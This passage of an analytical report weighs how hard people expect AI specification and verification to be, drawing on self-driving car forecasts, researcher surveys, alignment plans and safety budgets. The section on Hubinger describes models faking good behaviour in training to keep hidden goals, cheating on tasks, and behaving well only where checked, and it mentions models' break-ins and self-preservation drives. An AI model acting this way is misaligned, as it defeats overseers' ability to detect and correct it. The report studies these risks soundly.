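Since 2024 the verifier has improved far more than the other two components. Clark Barrett of Stanford, who helped write the proposal, now co-runs &Truth, a start-up that aims to verify software in hours or days instead of years. This progress weakens premise 4 for conventional software, including the software that confines an AI model, limits its access and checks its plans. If a developer can specify that software clearly, proving it correct may soon be one of the cheaper parts of the job.

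Premise 4 still holds for general-purpose models themselves. AI tools haven't removed the difficulty, because they have mostly made it easier to prove statements that people had already managed to write. The premise could quickly stop being true if AI also became good at writing specifications and world models that people could check, so any estimate of how hard this work is should include the date it was made.

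## Self-driving cars: forecasts and outcomes

Driverless cars are the safety-critical AI system with the longest public record of forecasts. Since about 2012, carmakers, officials, engineers and ordinary people have predicted the year when cars would drive themselves, and many of those years have passed. The forecasts are only indirect evidence of how people judge difficulty, because they give dates rather than amounts of work, and a company can miss a date by running out of money or changing its plans. Even so, they are rare evidence of how well people estimate the time it takes to make an AI system safe enough for public roads.

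"Driverless" could mean a taxi service in a mapped part of a city, a car that anyone could buy, or a car that can go wherever a human driver can. The taxi service is the easiest, because the company chooses which streets and weather its cars drive in and can keep staff ready to help.

### Forecasts and what happened

Most of the company and government forecasts in the table come from Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web list that ends in 2017, and from *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, in which Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues review published timelines. Robotics and Automation News' *New study by BDO shows when driverless cars will arrive* (2018) gives an average of the industry's own predictions, calculated by the accounting firm BDO. Underwood questioned 20 specialists three times over a year for *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle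 Systems*. Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues surveyed 18,970 people in 128 countries for *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* The roboticist Rodney Brooks published his own forecasts in 2018 and scores them every January, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

| Forecaster | Claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Google's cars on the market by 2018 | Missed; the project became a taxi service |
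| Nissan, 2013 | Cars on sale by 2020 that drive themselves in city traffic | Missed |
| Insurance Information Institute's president, 2013 | Truly autonomous cars populate US roads by 2028–2032 | Not yet due |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2014 | Owners can sleep through a journey in five or six years | Missed |
| Underwood's panel, 2014 | Self-driving on some city streets in about ten years | About right |
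| Underwood's panel, 2014 | Cars that need no driver on any road by 2030 (median) | Not yet due |
| US transport secretary, 2015 | In use all over the world by 2025 | Missed; taxis ran in some cities |
| Ford, 2016 | Fleets of cars without steering wheels by 2021 | Missed |
| Cruise, owned by General Motors, 2017 | City taxi service at scale by 2019 | Launched in 2022, closed by 2024 |
| BDO's industry average, 2018 | Ready for highways and city streets in early 2021 | Missed, apart from a limited service in Phoenix |
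| Brooks, 2018 | No city taxi with free choice of pick-up point before 2032 | Too pessimistic by about eight years |
| The public, 2014–2019 | Most cars in their country fully automatic by 2030 (median) | Not yet due, but very unlikely |

Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 of 36 company forecasts as missed by September 2022, six of them Tesla's. Most of the others were not yet due. Brooks lists 20 forecasts by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of those as fulfilled. The two lists overlap and neither is complete, so they can't give an exact failure rate. But a fair sample would have to look very different from these lists to show that the industry forecast well.

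### Whether outsiders did worse

If the goal is a general taxi service, Brin allowed six years and Google's project, now a separate company called Waymo, took twelve to offer one in San Francisco, an overrun of 100%. This measure is generous to Brin, because he had promised cars on the market. Cruise allowed two years and took five, an overrun of 150%. Brooks, an expert who was not building these cars, allowed at least 14 years for something that took about six, which is at least 57% less time than he allowed.

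Underwood's panel, whose members came mainly from the car industry, was almost exactly right about city streets but did less well on problems that looked easier. Even its cautious members expected cars to drive themselves on freeways, with a human ready to take over, by 2019. Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW all forecast cars with that level of automation for 2020 to 2022, and Agrawal and colleagues marked all three forecasts as missed.

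The panel answered anonymously, whereas Brin and Musk were promoting a product. Greentech Media's *Not So Fast. Fully Autonomous Vehicles Are More Than a Decade Away* describes a live poll of 300 automotive, energy and technology executives that shows the same contrast. Nearly three quarters of them thought Americans would be unable to buy a car that could drive itself anywhere before 2030. So the industry's public forecasts were probably more optimistic than many insiders were, for much the same reasons that promoters of other projects understate costs.

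Agrawal and colleagues found that researchers and public bodies also gave longer forecasts for driverless cars than companies did. The median was about six years for researchers and public bodies, 4.5 for companies planning to sell cars, and 3.5 for those planning taxis or deliveries. These medians combine different kinds of claims from different years, and even six years was usually too short.

Some company forecasters learned from their mistakes. In 2014 Chris Urmson, then at Google, predicted that his son would not need a driving licence on reaching driving age in 2019. In 2019 Urmson said there might be thousands of driverless vehicles on the road by 2024. Waymo had 1,500 by May 2025, so his second forecast was close.

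The public's median forecast for when most cars would drive themselves was 2030, ten years earlier than that of a comparison group of 38 students and staff at a Dutch technical university. The public may have expected too little technical difficulty, but the forecast also depends heavily on how quickly people replace their cars. Bazilinskyy and colleagues point out that electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, took 20 years to go from its introduction to most registered American vehicles. If driverless technology spread at that speed, carmakers would have had to introduce it in 2010 for the public's forecast to come true. Much of the public's mistake may therefore have been about car sales instead of the difficulty of making a car safe.

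People who had heard of Google's car or Tesla's Autopilot gave earlier dates than people who hadn't. This supports the narrower version of premise 2, that outsiders are too optimistic when most of what they have heard about a technology is good news. But this is a correlation, and people who already expected driverless cars soon may have paid more attention to such news.

On the forecasts that have fallen due, outsiders did no worse than insiders. Companies' public announcements did worst.

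### Cities, miles and crashes

Waymo expanded to 14 cities in September 2026 when it opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month. But it now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Amazon's Zoox was running small free services in Las Vegas and San Francisco at the start of the year. In June, Tesla was still missing Musk's target dates for unsupervised driving, according to CleanTechnica (2026, *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered*).

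Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. The largest peer-reviewed comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises that study and an earlier one by the same group. The earlier study covered 7.1 million miles and found that Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human rate, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. The larger study divided crashes into eleven types and found the biggest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

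Insurance claims give a similar result. Over 25.3 million miles, property damage claims were 88% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% less frequent, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with newer human-driven cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo's researchers took part in these studies, but insurers and police had recorded much of the data.

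This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the human rate, 200 million miles would produce only about two deaths, and even with no deaths, it would take 275 million miles to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. The record also doesn't cover places where Waymo has not yet driven much, such as cities with heavy snow.

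The cars also get some human help. When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can send a request to a person in a control room, who looks through the car's cameras and advises it. Companies don't publish how often this happens. Brooks thinks it happens every few miles, and he does not count such taxis as fully driverless. He also describes an app that pays people about $20 to go to a stuck car and fix a simple problem, such as a door that a passenger left open.

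### What companies spent

In 2016, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft predicted that driverless cars would come to provide most of its rides (Gizmodo, *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*). In 2021, Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota for $550 million. Lyft expected the sale to save it about $100 million a year (Diana, 2021, *Revisiting Autonomous Vehicles*). Uber had already sold its division.

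Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion. The whole industry had spent about $100 billion by then, according to an estimate Brooks took from Bloomberg. General Motors suspended Cruise's service in late 2023 and closed the company a year later. Waymo, the most successful firm, was earning about $350 million a year at the start of 2026.

Cost overruns usually can't be calculated from these sums, because companies announced launch dates freely but seldom said how much they expected the whole project to cost. A missed date still implies extra cost, because the company has to pay its engineers for longer.

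### Why the cars were late

Early development of self-driving cars went quickly. Autocar Pro's *Sensing the path ahead for autonomous cars* quotes Nick Rogers, then head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, who thought that carmakers could get 80% of the way "very, very quickly". He expected the rest to take longer because a fully autonomous car must have no accidents. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) attributes years of delay to a long tail of rare, difficult situations.

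Brooks encountered one of these situations outside his house in 2025. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet from a truck on a steep, narrow street when an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards the car to make it back up, but it tried twice more before turning around, probably with a remote worker's help. No developer could list every such situation in advance, so developers add to the specification as the cars encounter new ones.

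Collecting evidence of safety also took time. Cruise gave this as a reason when it postponed its 2019 launch. Its chief executive said it would greatly increase its "testing and validation miles" to reach the performance and safety validation it needed, according to Emerj, an AI research and publishing company. He had an interest in presenting the delay as caution. But Google's car could complete a trip without a driver long before the company was ready to let it complete millions. Google gave its first driverless ride on public roads in 2015, five years before Waymo offered such rides to selected customers in Phoenix and nine years before it had a general service in San Francisco.

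Those nine years are hard to divide between improving the cars and verifying them, because the same test driving exposed faults for engineers to fix and, when it exposed none, added to the evidence of safety. Waymo and other developers have published accounts of their safety cases, the structured arguments that a car is safe enough to release. These accounts describe methods and criteria, but not how many hours each part took.

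Official investigations give clearer evidence of what specifications left out. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but that Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The board put the immediate blame on the human safety driver, who was looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's procedures for assessing risk.

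In Cruise's worst accident, in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, mistook the impact for a minor side collision, and pulled over as its software required, dragging her along the road. The requirement to pull over was sensible in most cases. Both accidents involved requirements faults much like those Lutz found in spacecraft software. They support the idea that specification was difficult, but two accidents are too few to tell how much of the delay that difficulty caused.

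Regulation explains less of the delay, although many people in the industry called it the largest barrier, according to Agrawal and colleagues, and American states did have different rules. By 2022, most states had passed laws that opened the way for driverless cars, but hardly any of the cars were ready. Waymo and Cruise asked California in 2021 for permission to charge for rides and had it by 2022, so that step took about a year at most. Authorities later ordered robotaxis off the streets because they caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and sometimes hurt people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). A regulator imposed that delay, but the reason was doubts about safety.

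Lack of money explains why some firms gave up, but not why the remaining firms were late. Waymo had Google's backing from the project's start in 2009 and still took about 15 years to open its service to the general public in San Francisco. Most of that delay seems to have come from making the cars handle rare situations and gathering evidence that they did so safely. The public record isn't detailed enough to divide the delay more precisely among its causes.

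### Wrong about dates, right about feasibility

On a kinder reading, the forecasters were right about what engineers could build and wrong only about when. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors promised automated cars by 1960, and engineers had been forecasting automated highways since the 1960s. Anyone who reasoned from that record in 2012 would have expected another failure and been wrong about self-driving taxis in cities. In a 2014 survey of 3,500 transport professionals in London, 30% thought highly automated cars would never be commonplace on British roads. That forecast could still prove right, but it seems much less likely to than it did in 2014.

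This reading fits taxis in mapped cities well, but not yet a car that people can buy and send anywhere, which is what Nissan and Musk had in mind. Waymo's chief executive said in 2018 that a car able to drive in all conditions without human help would never exist.

Being right about what the technology could eventually do is little comfort to a funder. Ford was right that fleets of driverless taxis were possible, but it had invested in Argo, which closed before it could run one at scale. A project that takes twice as long as planned can still succeed if its owner pays for the extra years, but most owners of these self-driving projects couldn't or wouldn't.

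### What carries over to general AI systems

A driverless car has the narrow job of taking people from one place to another without hitting anything. Its developers can compare it with human drivers on the same streets, and police and insurers count most of the serious failures. A general AI model may write software, give medical advice and do research. Many of these tasks have no known human failure rate for comparison, and some of the model's worst failures, such as misleading a user, may leave no record. If 15 years was a reasonable time for driverless cars, verifying a general model to the same standard could easily take longer, although testing copies of a model costs much less than testing cars.

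Other safety-critical AI systems will probably also have a long gap between a first success and a dependable service, and a risk that many copies will fail together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. But so many cars sent requests for human confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked the streets. Testing one car at a dark junction would not have revealed this problem. Because the cars relied on these staff, an estimate of the cost of a safe AI system should also include the people who supervise it after release.

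Underestimating the safety work made driverless cars late. The same mistake might not delay a general AI system at all, because its developers have much more freedom than developers of driverless cars to release a product before they finish checking it. Millions of people used chatbots that often made things up, whereas a taxi that often hit pedestrians would be off the road within days.

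## What people believe about the difficulty of safe AI, and what they budgeted

Premise 5 is that outsiders have not allowed for how hard advanced AI is to specify and verify. Surveys are more direct evidence on this than budgets and deadlines, although their questions rarely match the premise exactly.

### What AI researchers say

In autumn 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Only about 10% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so most were experts in a neighbouring field, not in AI safety itself.

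Some of the respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a system pursuing a goal will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Asked how hard this specification problem was compared with other problems in AI, 36% said harder and 21% said much harder.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked the same question in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and AI Impacts repeated it in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

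| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder than other AI problems | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| Very important, or among the most important problems | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The share choosing "harder" or "much harder" rose from 33% to 57% between 2016 and 2022 and then stayed there. The 2022 survey closed in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the publicity about chatbots can't explain the rise. The 2023 survey covered four more venues than the earlier ones, but researchers from the original two venues and those from the four new ones gave very similar answers.

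These figures count against premise 5, at least for AI researchers, but the question was about relative difficulty. Someone who thinks a typical AI problem takes ten person-years might call alignment "much harder" and mean fifty person-years, or a million. People could also be right that alignment is harder than other AI problems and still overestimate its difficulty, if AI problems in general turned out to be easier than expected.

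Only 15% of the people contacted took part. The invitations were vague about the topic, which should have limited the number who joined because they already cared about AI risk. But people in industry, who build most of the largest models, were underrepresented.

Two other questions in the 2023 survey are closer to verification. About 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, while 20% thought it likely or very likely. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that by 2043 at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

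An earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that 82% of respondents thought it likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. People who expected specification and verification to be quick would probably not have given this answer. The respondents who did may still have underestimated the work, but they had allowed for a good deal of it.

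### Whether familiarity goes with concern

People in AI safety often suspect that sceptical colleagues don't know the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. One idea in the survey was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

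Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of this idea, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore come across the term.

Familiarity was weakly associated with concern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The gap was wider on a more practical question. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

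About ten safety researchers probably account for part of this pattern. Field recruited most of them through a fellowship on AI safety, and they knew the terms and worried much more than everyone else. The academics and engineers alone would be a better test, but Field doesn't give separate correlations for them.

An experiment in the same survey also casts doubt on the idea that ignorance causes scepticism. Field randomly assigned participants to read either one of three short texts about the dangers of advanced technology, including an excerpt from Russell, or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, but if sceptics had only been missing the basic argument, Russell's excerpt should have had some effect. Of the participants, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives towards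 self-preservation and control, so many also seem to have held this idea without knowing its name.

In the larger survey, by Grace and colleagues, two tables appear to conflict on whether people who have thought more about the subject are more pessimistic. In one, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about it put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. The other gives both groups a median of 5%. If the groups are the same, one table must be wrong, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median can't be 5%. Even a clear association would be hard to interpret, since people who are already worried about AI probably spend more time thinking about it.

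People's concern about AI is also a poor measure of how difficult they think it is to make AI safe. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that human-beating scientific AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but someone can believe that and still expect the safety work to be enormous. The statement about turning AI systems off is more useful, because anyone who believes that an off switch will always work has little reason to expect a long verification job. In the sample, 35% agreed with it. This is the best evidence for premise 5 in either survey, but those who agreed were a minority of a small sample, and the response rate was about 10%.

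### What public polls measure

Public polls on AI generally ask about worry, trust and jobs. Grace and colleagues compare their results with three polls from 2023. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 American voters, about 80% considered misinformation spread by AI an important concern. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, 85% were concerned about misleading video and audio. Gallup found that 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

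None of these questions measures how much work people think safe AI would take. People worry about drunk drivers without thinking that staying sober is technically difficult. Someone worried about AI might believe that making it safe is very hard, or that it is easy but companies won't make the effort.

A poll that did ask about difficulty would need very careful wording. In a forecasting project that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing example odds for other rare events. Most people have even less sense of what 10,000 person-years of engineering means, so a pollster who offered the Apollo programme as a comparison would probably get answers close to Apollo's figure.

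The same project asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median answer was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. This fits the idea that outsiders expect less trouble, but the lower figure could also mean that the superforecasters doubted that very powerful AI would arrive, or that they expected people to do the safety work in time.

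In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. If they were right, the public might well overestimate the difficulty of making AI safe rather than underestimate it. Premise 5 is therefore untested for members of the public.

### From steam engines to P versus NP

When people are asked whether alignment is "harder than other AI problems", their answers don't show whether they think it is a job for a few good engineers or as hard as a Moon landing. Chris Olah's scale at least gets people to say roughly how hard they think it is. It runs from trivial through the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP to impossible.

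Engineers solve a steam-engine problem by building, watching what breaks and fixing it. An Apollo problem has a clear goal, but reaching it takes a huge organised effort, much of it spent testing parts before a flight in which failure could kill the crew. P versus NP needs an idea that nobody has had yet. The scale doesn't measure effort, but it is useful for asking what kind of evidence would place alignment at one point rather than another.

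On this scale, Hubinger puts the problem between trivial and the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, such as a model cheating on a task, and he expects them to manage that. He considers most current models fairly well aligned, but argues that this is weak evidence about the harder levels, because current models would probably look much the same even if alignment were as hard as the Apollo program.

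People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, which gives developers a correct answer to train towards. A system much more capable than its overseers could make mistakes too subtle for them to notice. A model can also behave well in the situations people check, but for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. Developers have already found models like this, but they could detect them, often because the models had written down their reasoning.

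Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit. This training rewards a model for gathering money and influence. A model that develops long-term goals of its own also has a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers don't change those goals. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from such training at 20–25%. His estimates were 10–15% for training that accidentally brings out a misaligned character, and 5–10% for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By late 2025 he had lowered the last figure to 1–5%, because larger models had not developed the problem.

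A calculation with invented percentages shows why good behaviour so far doesn't change his view much. Suppose someone starts with even odds that alignment is easy or hard. Models at today's level would have a 95% chance of looking fine if it is easy, and an 80% chance if it is hard. Seeing that they look fine then reduces the probability that it is hard from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46%. Someone who thinks a hard problem would have caused obvious trouble by now should use a figure much lower than 80%.

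The argument is sound, but it shows only that making AI safe might take as much work as the Apollo program, which isn't enough for a funder to set a budget.

It is also a year old, and some of the evidence Hubinger was waiting for may now exist. Anthropic needed weeks to decide what its models' break-ins meant, even with complete transcripts. This suggests reading transcripts is already becoming a less reliable check, though not that it has stopped working.

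### The case for the easier end

Hubinger concedes that learning to predict text has not produced models with hidden aims of their own, and that the failures developers have found were mostly visible and often fixable. The best case that alignment is easier than feared starts with these concessions. Transformer also reports that parts of alignment are proving easier than researchers had feared.

Optimists can add that AI may do most of the remaining work. If developers can build one trustworthy AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, they can run thousands of copies to work on the harder problems. Even a job that needs as much labour as Apollo and the rocketry before it, about 3.5 million person-years, could then be feasible. If AI did 99.9% of it, people would have to do 3,500 person-years, less than the lowest estimate for making steam engines safe.

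Hubinger supports this plan but thinks people would still need to work on the hard parts. Developers would first have to align the automated researcher, which may involve some of the hard problems. They would also need to know what to ask it for and how to judge its progress. Jan Leike, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

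*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that using AIs to do alignment research could produce a convincing safety case for a dangerous system, even if those AIs are honest. Nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced system is aligned, so researchers have to measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much the results mean. People find these judgments hard to supervise. According to the paper, the AIs would make systematic errors in them that nobody would notice.

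Adding more copies of the same model as reviewers would help less than one might expect, because the copies share weights and training data, so a flaw that one misses the others may miss too. Human reviewers also share biases, though probably to a lesser extent.

This objection shows that checking the research could use up the labour saved in doing it, but not that automation will fail. In the Apollo example, if people had to spend one hour checking for every hundred hours of AI work, checking alone would take about 35,000 person-years, ten times the human work in the optimistic version.

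Some people believe AI alignment cannot be solved. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes that position in its title and asks researchers to consider other uses for the resources. If it is right, any estimate of what it would cost to solve alignment is too low.

With opinion this divided, it seems reasonable to try to measure the difficulty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any government-backed project to build human-level AI make this an early priority. Persistent trouble with deception, or with users talking models out of their safety rules, would suggest a harder problem, while fixes that keep working as models grow would suggest an easier one. A funder could set such indicators before paying for the next stage of the work, without having to choose a point on Olah's scale in advance.

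### Four years and 20% of the compute

Plans can show what people believe more clearly than surveys, because planners have to name a date or an amount. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, the best-known plan for aligning very advanced AI, announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Leike to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

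The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. It would need a way to train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge. For verification, it would need to check the resulting system and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the process detected them. OpenAI also said that a solution would have to come with evidence that convinced other researchers, which is a higher standard than convincing its own staff.

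This plan involved little human labour. The team had about 25 members when it closed. At that size, it would have done 100 person-years of work in four years, about five times the work the seL4 group did to verify one small kernel. Other OpenAI teams were supposed to help, and the company was still hiring, so the total would have been higher. But the plan clearly relied on AI to do most of the work.

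OpenAI called its four-year goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed, but it was optimistic that a focused effort could succeed. The date was therefore partly a target and partly a sign that two leading insiders thought the job might take only that long. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, an outside commentary on the announcement, welcomed the resources but was deeply sceptical, because the commentator couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts easier.

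Leike called the resources promised to OpenAI's alignment initiative the largest investment in alignment ever made, and thought they probably exceeded everything humanity had spent on alignment until then, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The team apparently never received the promised computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work as saying that its share never came close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned.

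One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised to alignment. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The difference matters when a company is growing fast. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled it annually, it would have 1,500 units over four years. Giving alignment 20 units a year would come to 80, or about 5% of the total, while giving it 20 units over the whole period would come to about 1%.

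Nobody can say whether the full plan would have worked, because the team existed for less than a quarter of the planned time and without the planned resources. The original deadline is still seven months away, so this isn't an overrun. OpenAI's leaders evidently don't think anyone has solved the problem, since they proposed in November 2026 to limit how capable AI becomes until companies can understand and monitor it better.

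For premise 5, who set the four-year deadline matters more than whether the team would have met it. Sutskever and Leike were among the most knowledgeable insiders in the field. If four years was far too short, the mistake was theirs, and an outsider who repeated the figure would only have been trusting the experts.

### A funder that expected one part to be harder

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made a mistake in the other direction. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, led by David Dalrymple, set out to develop the combination of world model, specification and proof that he and his colleagues had proposed in 2024. ARIA planned to build mathematical tools for writing the models and specifications and checking the proofs, and to pay a dedicated team £18 million to develop specialised machine learning that could use those tools.

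In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the abilities that the specialised team was supposed to develop. He already thought the agency would probably choose none of the applicants, and when a colleague asked why they didn't just stop, he quickly agreed.

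So a well-informed funder had overestimated the cost of one part of the job. AI models' later success at writing proofs suggests that Dalrymple was right to change course, though a forecast that general models will soon do something doesn't show that they can. If ARIA had kept to its original estimate, it might have spent nearly a third of the programme's budget on abilities that AI companies were about to supply.

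ARIA widened the other part of the programme so that the tools would also cover ordinary software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between systems such as power grids. ARIA did not conclude that safe AI would be cheap. It had overestimated the cost of producing the proofs, which is weak evidence about the cost of deciding what to prove.

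### What a small budget means

Nobody has complete figures for spending on AI safety, because AI companies seldom publish what they spend on it internally. The public commitments below give an idea of the scale, but they cover different periods and kinds of work, and the work described may have changed before some of the money arrived.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt, 2023 | $10 million | Grants for outside research on aligning superhuman AI |
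| ARIA, from 2024 | £59 million | Safeguarded AI programme |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million | One call for proposals in technical AI safety |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, by early 2026 | £27 million | Alignment Project grants |

The grants in the table total about $160 million, less than 0.1% of what Apollo cost in today's money. In 2025 alone, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $350 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. Even if the companies spend many times the grant total on internal safety work, safety gets a small share of the money going into AI.

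The size of a grant doesn't show how large the funder thinks the job is. Two foundations might each give $10 million, one believing that this will pay for the whole solution and the other believing that the solution will cost $10 billion and hoping that governments will pay for the rest. Their accounts would show the same amount, although one estimate is a thousand times the other.

Funders also have reasons to spend less than they think the job needs. There may be too few capable researchers to use more money well. A funder that expects AI to make research much cheaper might wait, just as ARIA decided not to pay for abilities it expected to get for free. A company may know that safety work is expensive and still prefer to spend its computing power on products that bring in revenue. Kahn's account of OpenAI fits that explanation at least as well as it fits a belief that alignment needed less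 computing power.

Surveys of AI researchers show that people can consider a problem hard and important without wanting to work on it first. In 2022, 58% of respondents to AI Impacts called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in AI, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems. Yet 40% thought it less valuable to work on at the time, and only 27% thought it more valuable. The 2023 survey had the same pattern. The people who fund AI researchers could also hold this combination of views.

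A budget is better evidence of how difficult a funder thinks the work is when the funder also states what the money should achieve and by when. OpenAI did this in 2023, so its plan is more informative than most grants. A grant of £1 million for "research on AI alignment" could be a sensible contribution to a job of almost any size. Funders could remove much of the doubt by publishing with each grant a range for the cost of the whole job, including the part they don't intend to pay for.

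## Forecasts of AI progress and the time left for safety work

A safety plan depends on forecasts of how long the safety work will take and when the AI system will arrive. Even if the first forecast is exactly right, the work can start too late if the system arrives sooner than expected. The second forecast is much easier to score, because an AI system either reaches a given result by a given date or doesn't.

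### Early forecasts

The first forecasts about AI were far too optimistic. John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

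Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that experts' predictions were hard to tell apart from non-experts'. Both groups often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. Forecasts that follow this pattern are of little use for planning, because the predicted date moves back as time passes.

Surveys of AI researchers have not followed that pattern so far. In 2016, their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. According to Grace and colleagues, that date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, so the wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. Because 24 years is within the old range again, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers were responding to evidence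 or repeating an old habit. Evidence seems the more likely explanation, since they also predicted earlier dates for 21 of 32 specific tasks.

The 2047 date is less reliable than it looks because the forecasts varied with how the question was asked. Researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116.

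A median is also the wrong number for a safety plan, because it leaves an even chance that the system arrives before the safety work is done. The 2023 forecast's median was 24 years away, but it gave a 10% chance of machines that could do every task by 2027. A planner who accepted only a 10% risk of being late therefore had four years, about as long as OpenAI allowed for its plan to align superintelligence.

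### The 2022 tournament

More recent forecasts have tended to be wrong in the other direction. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

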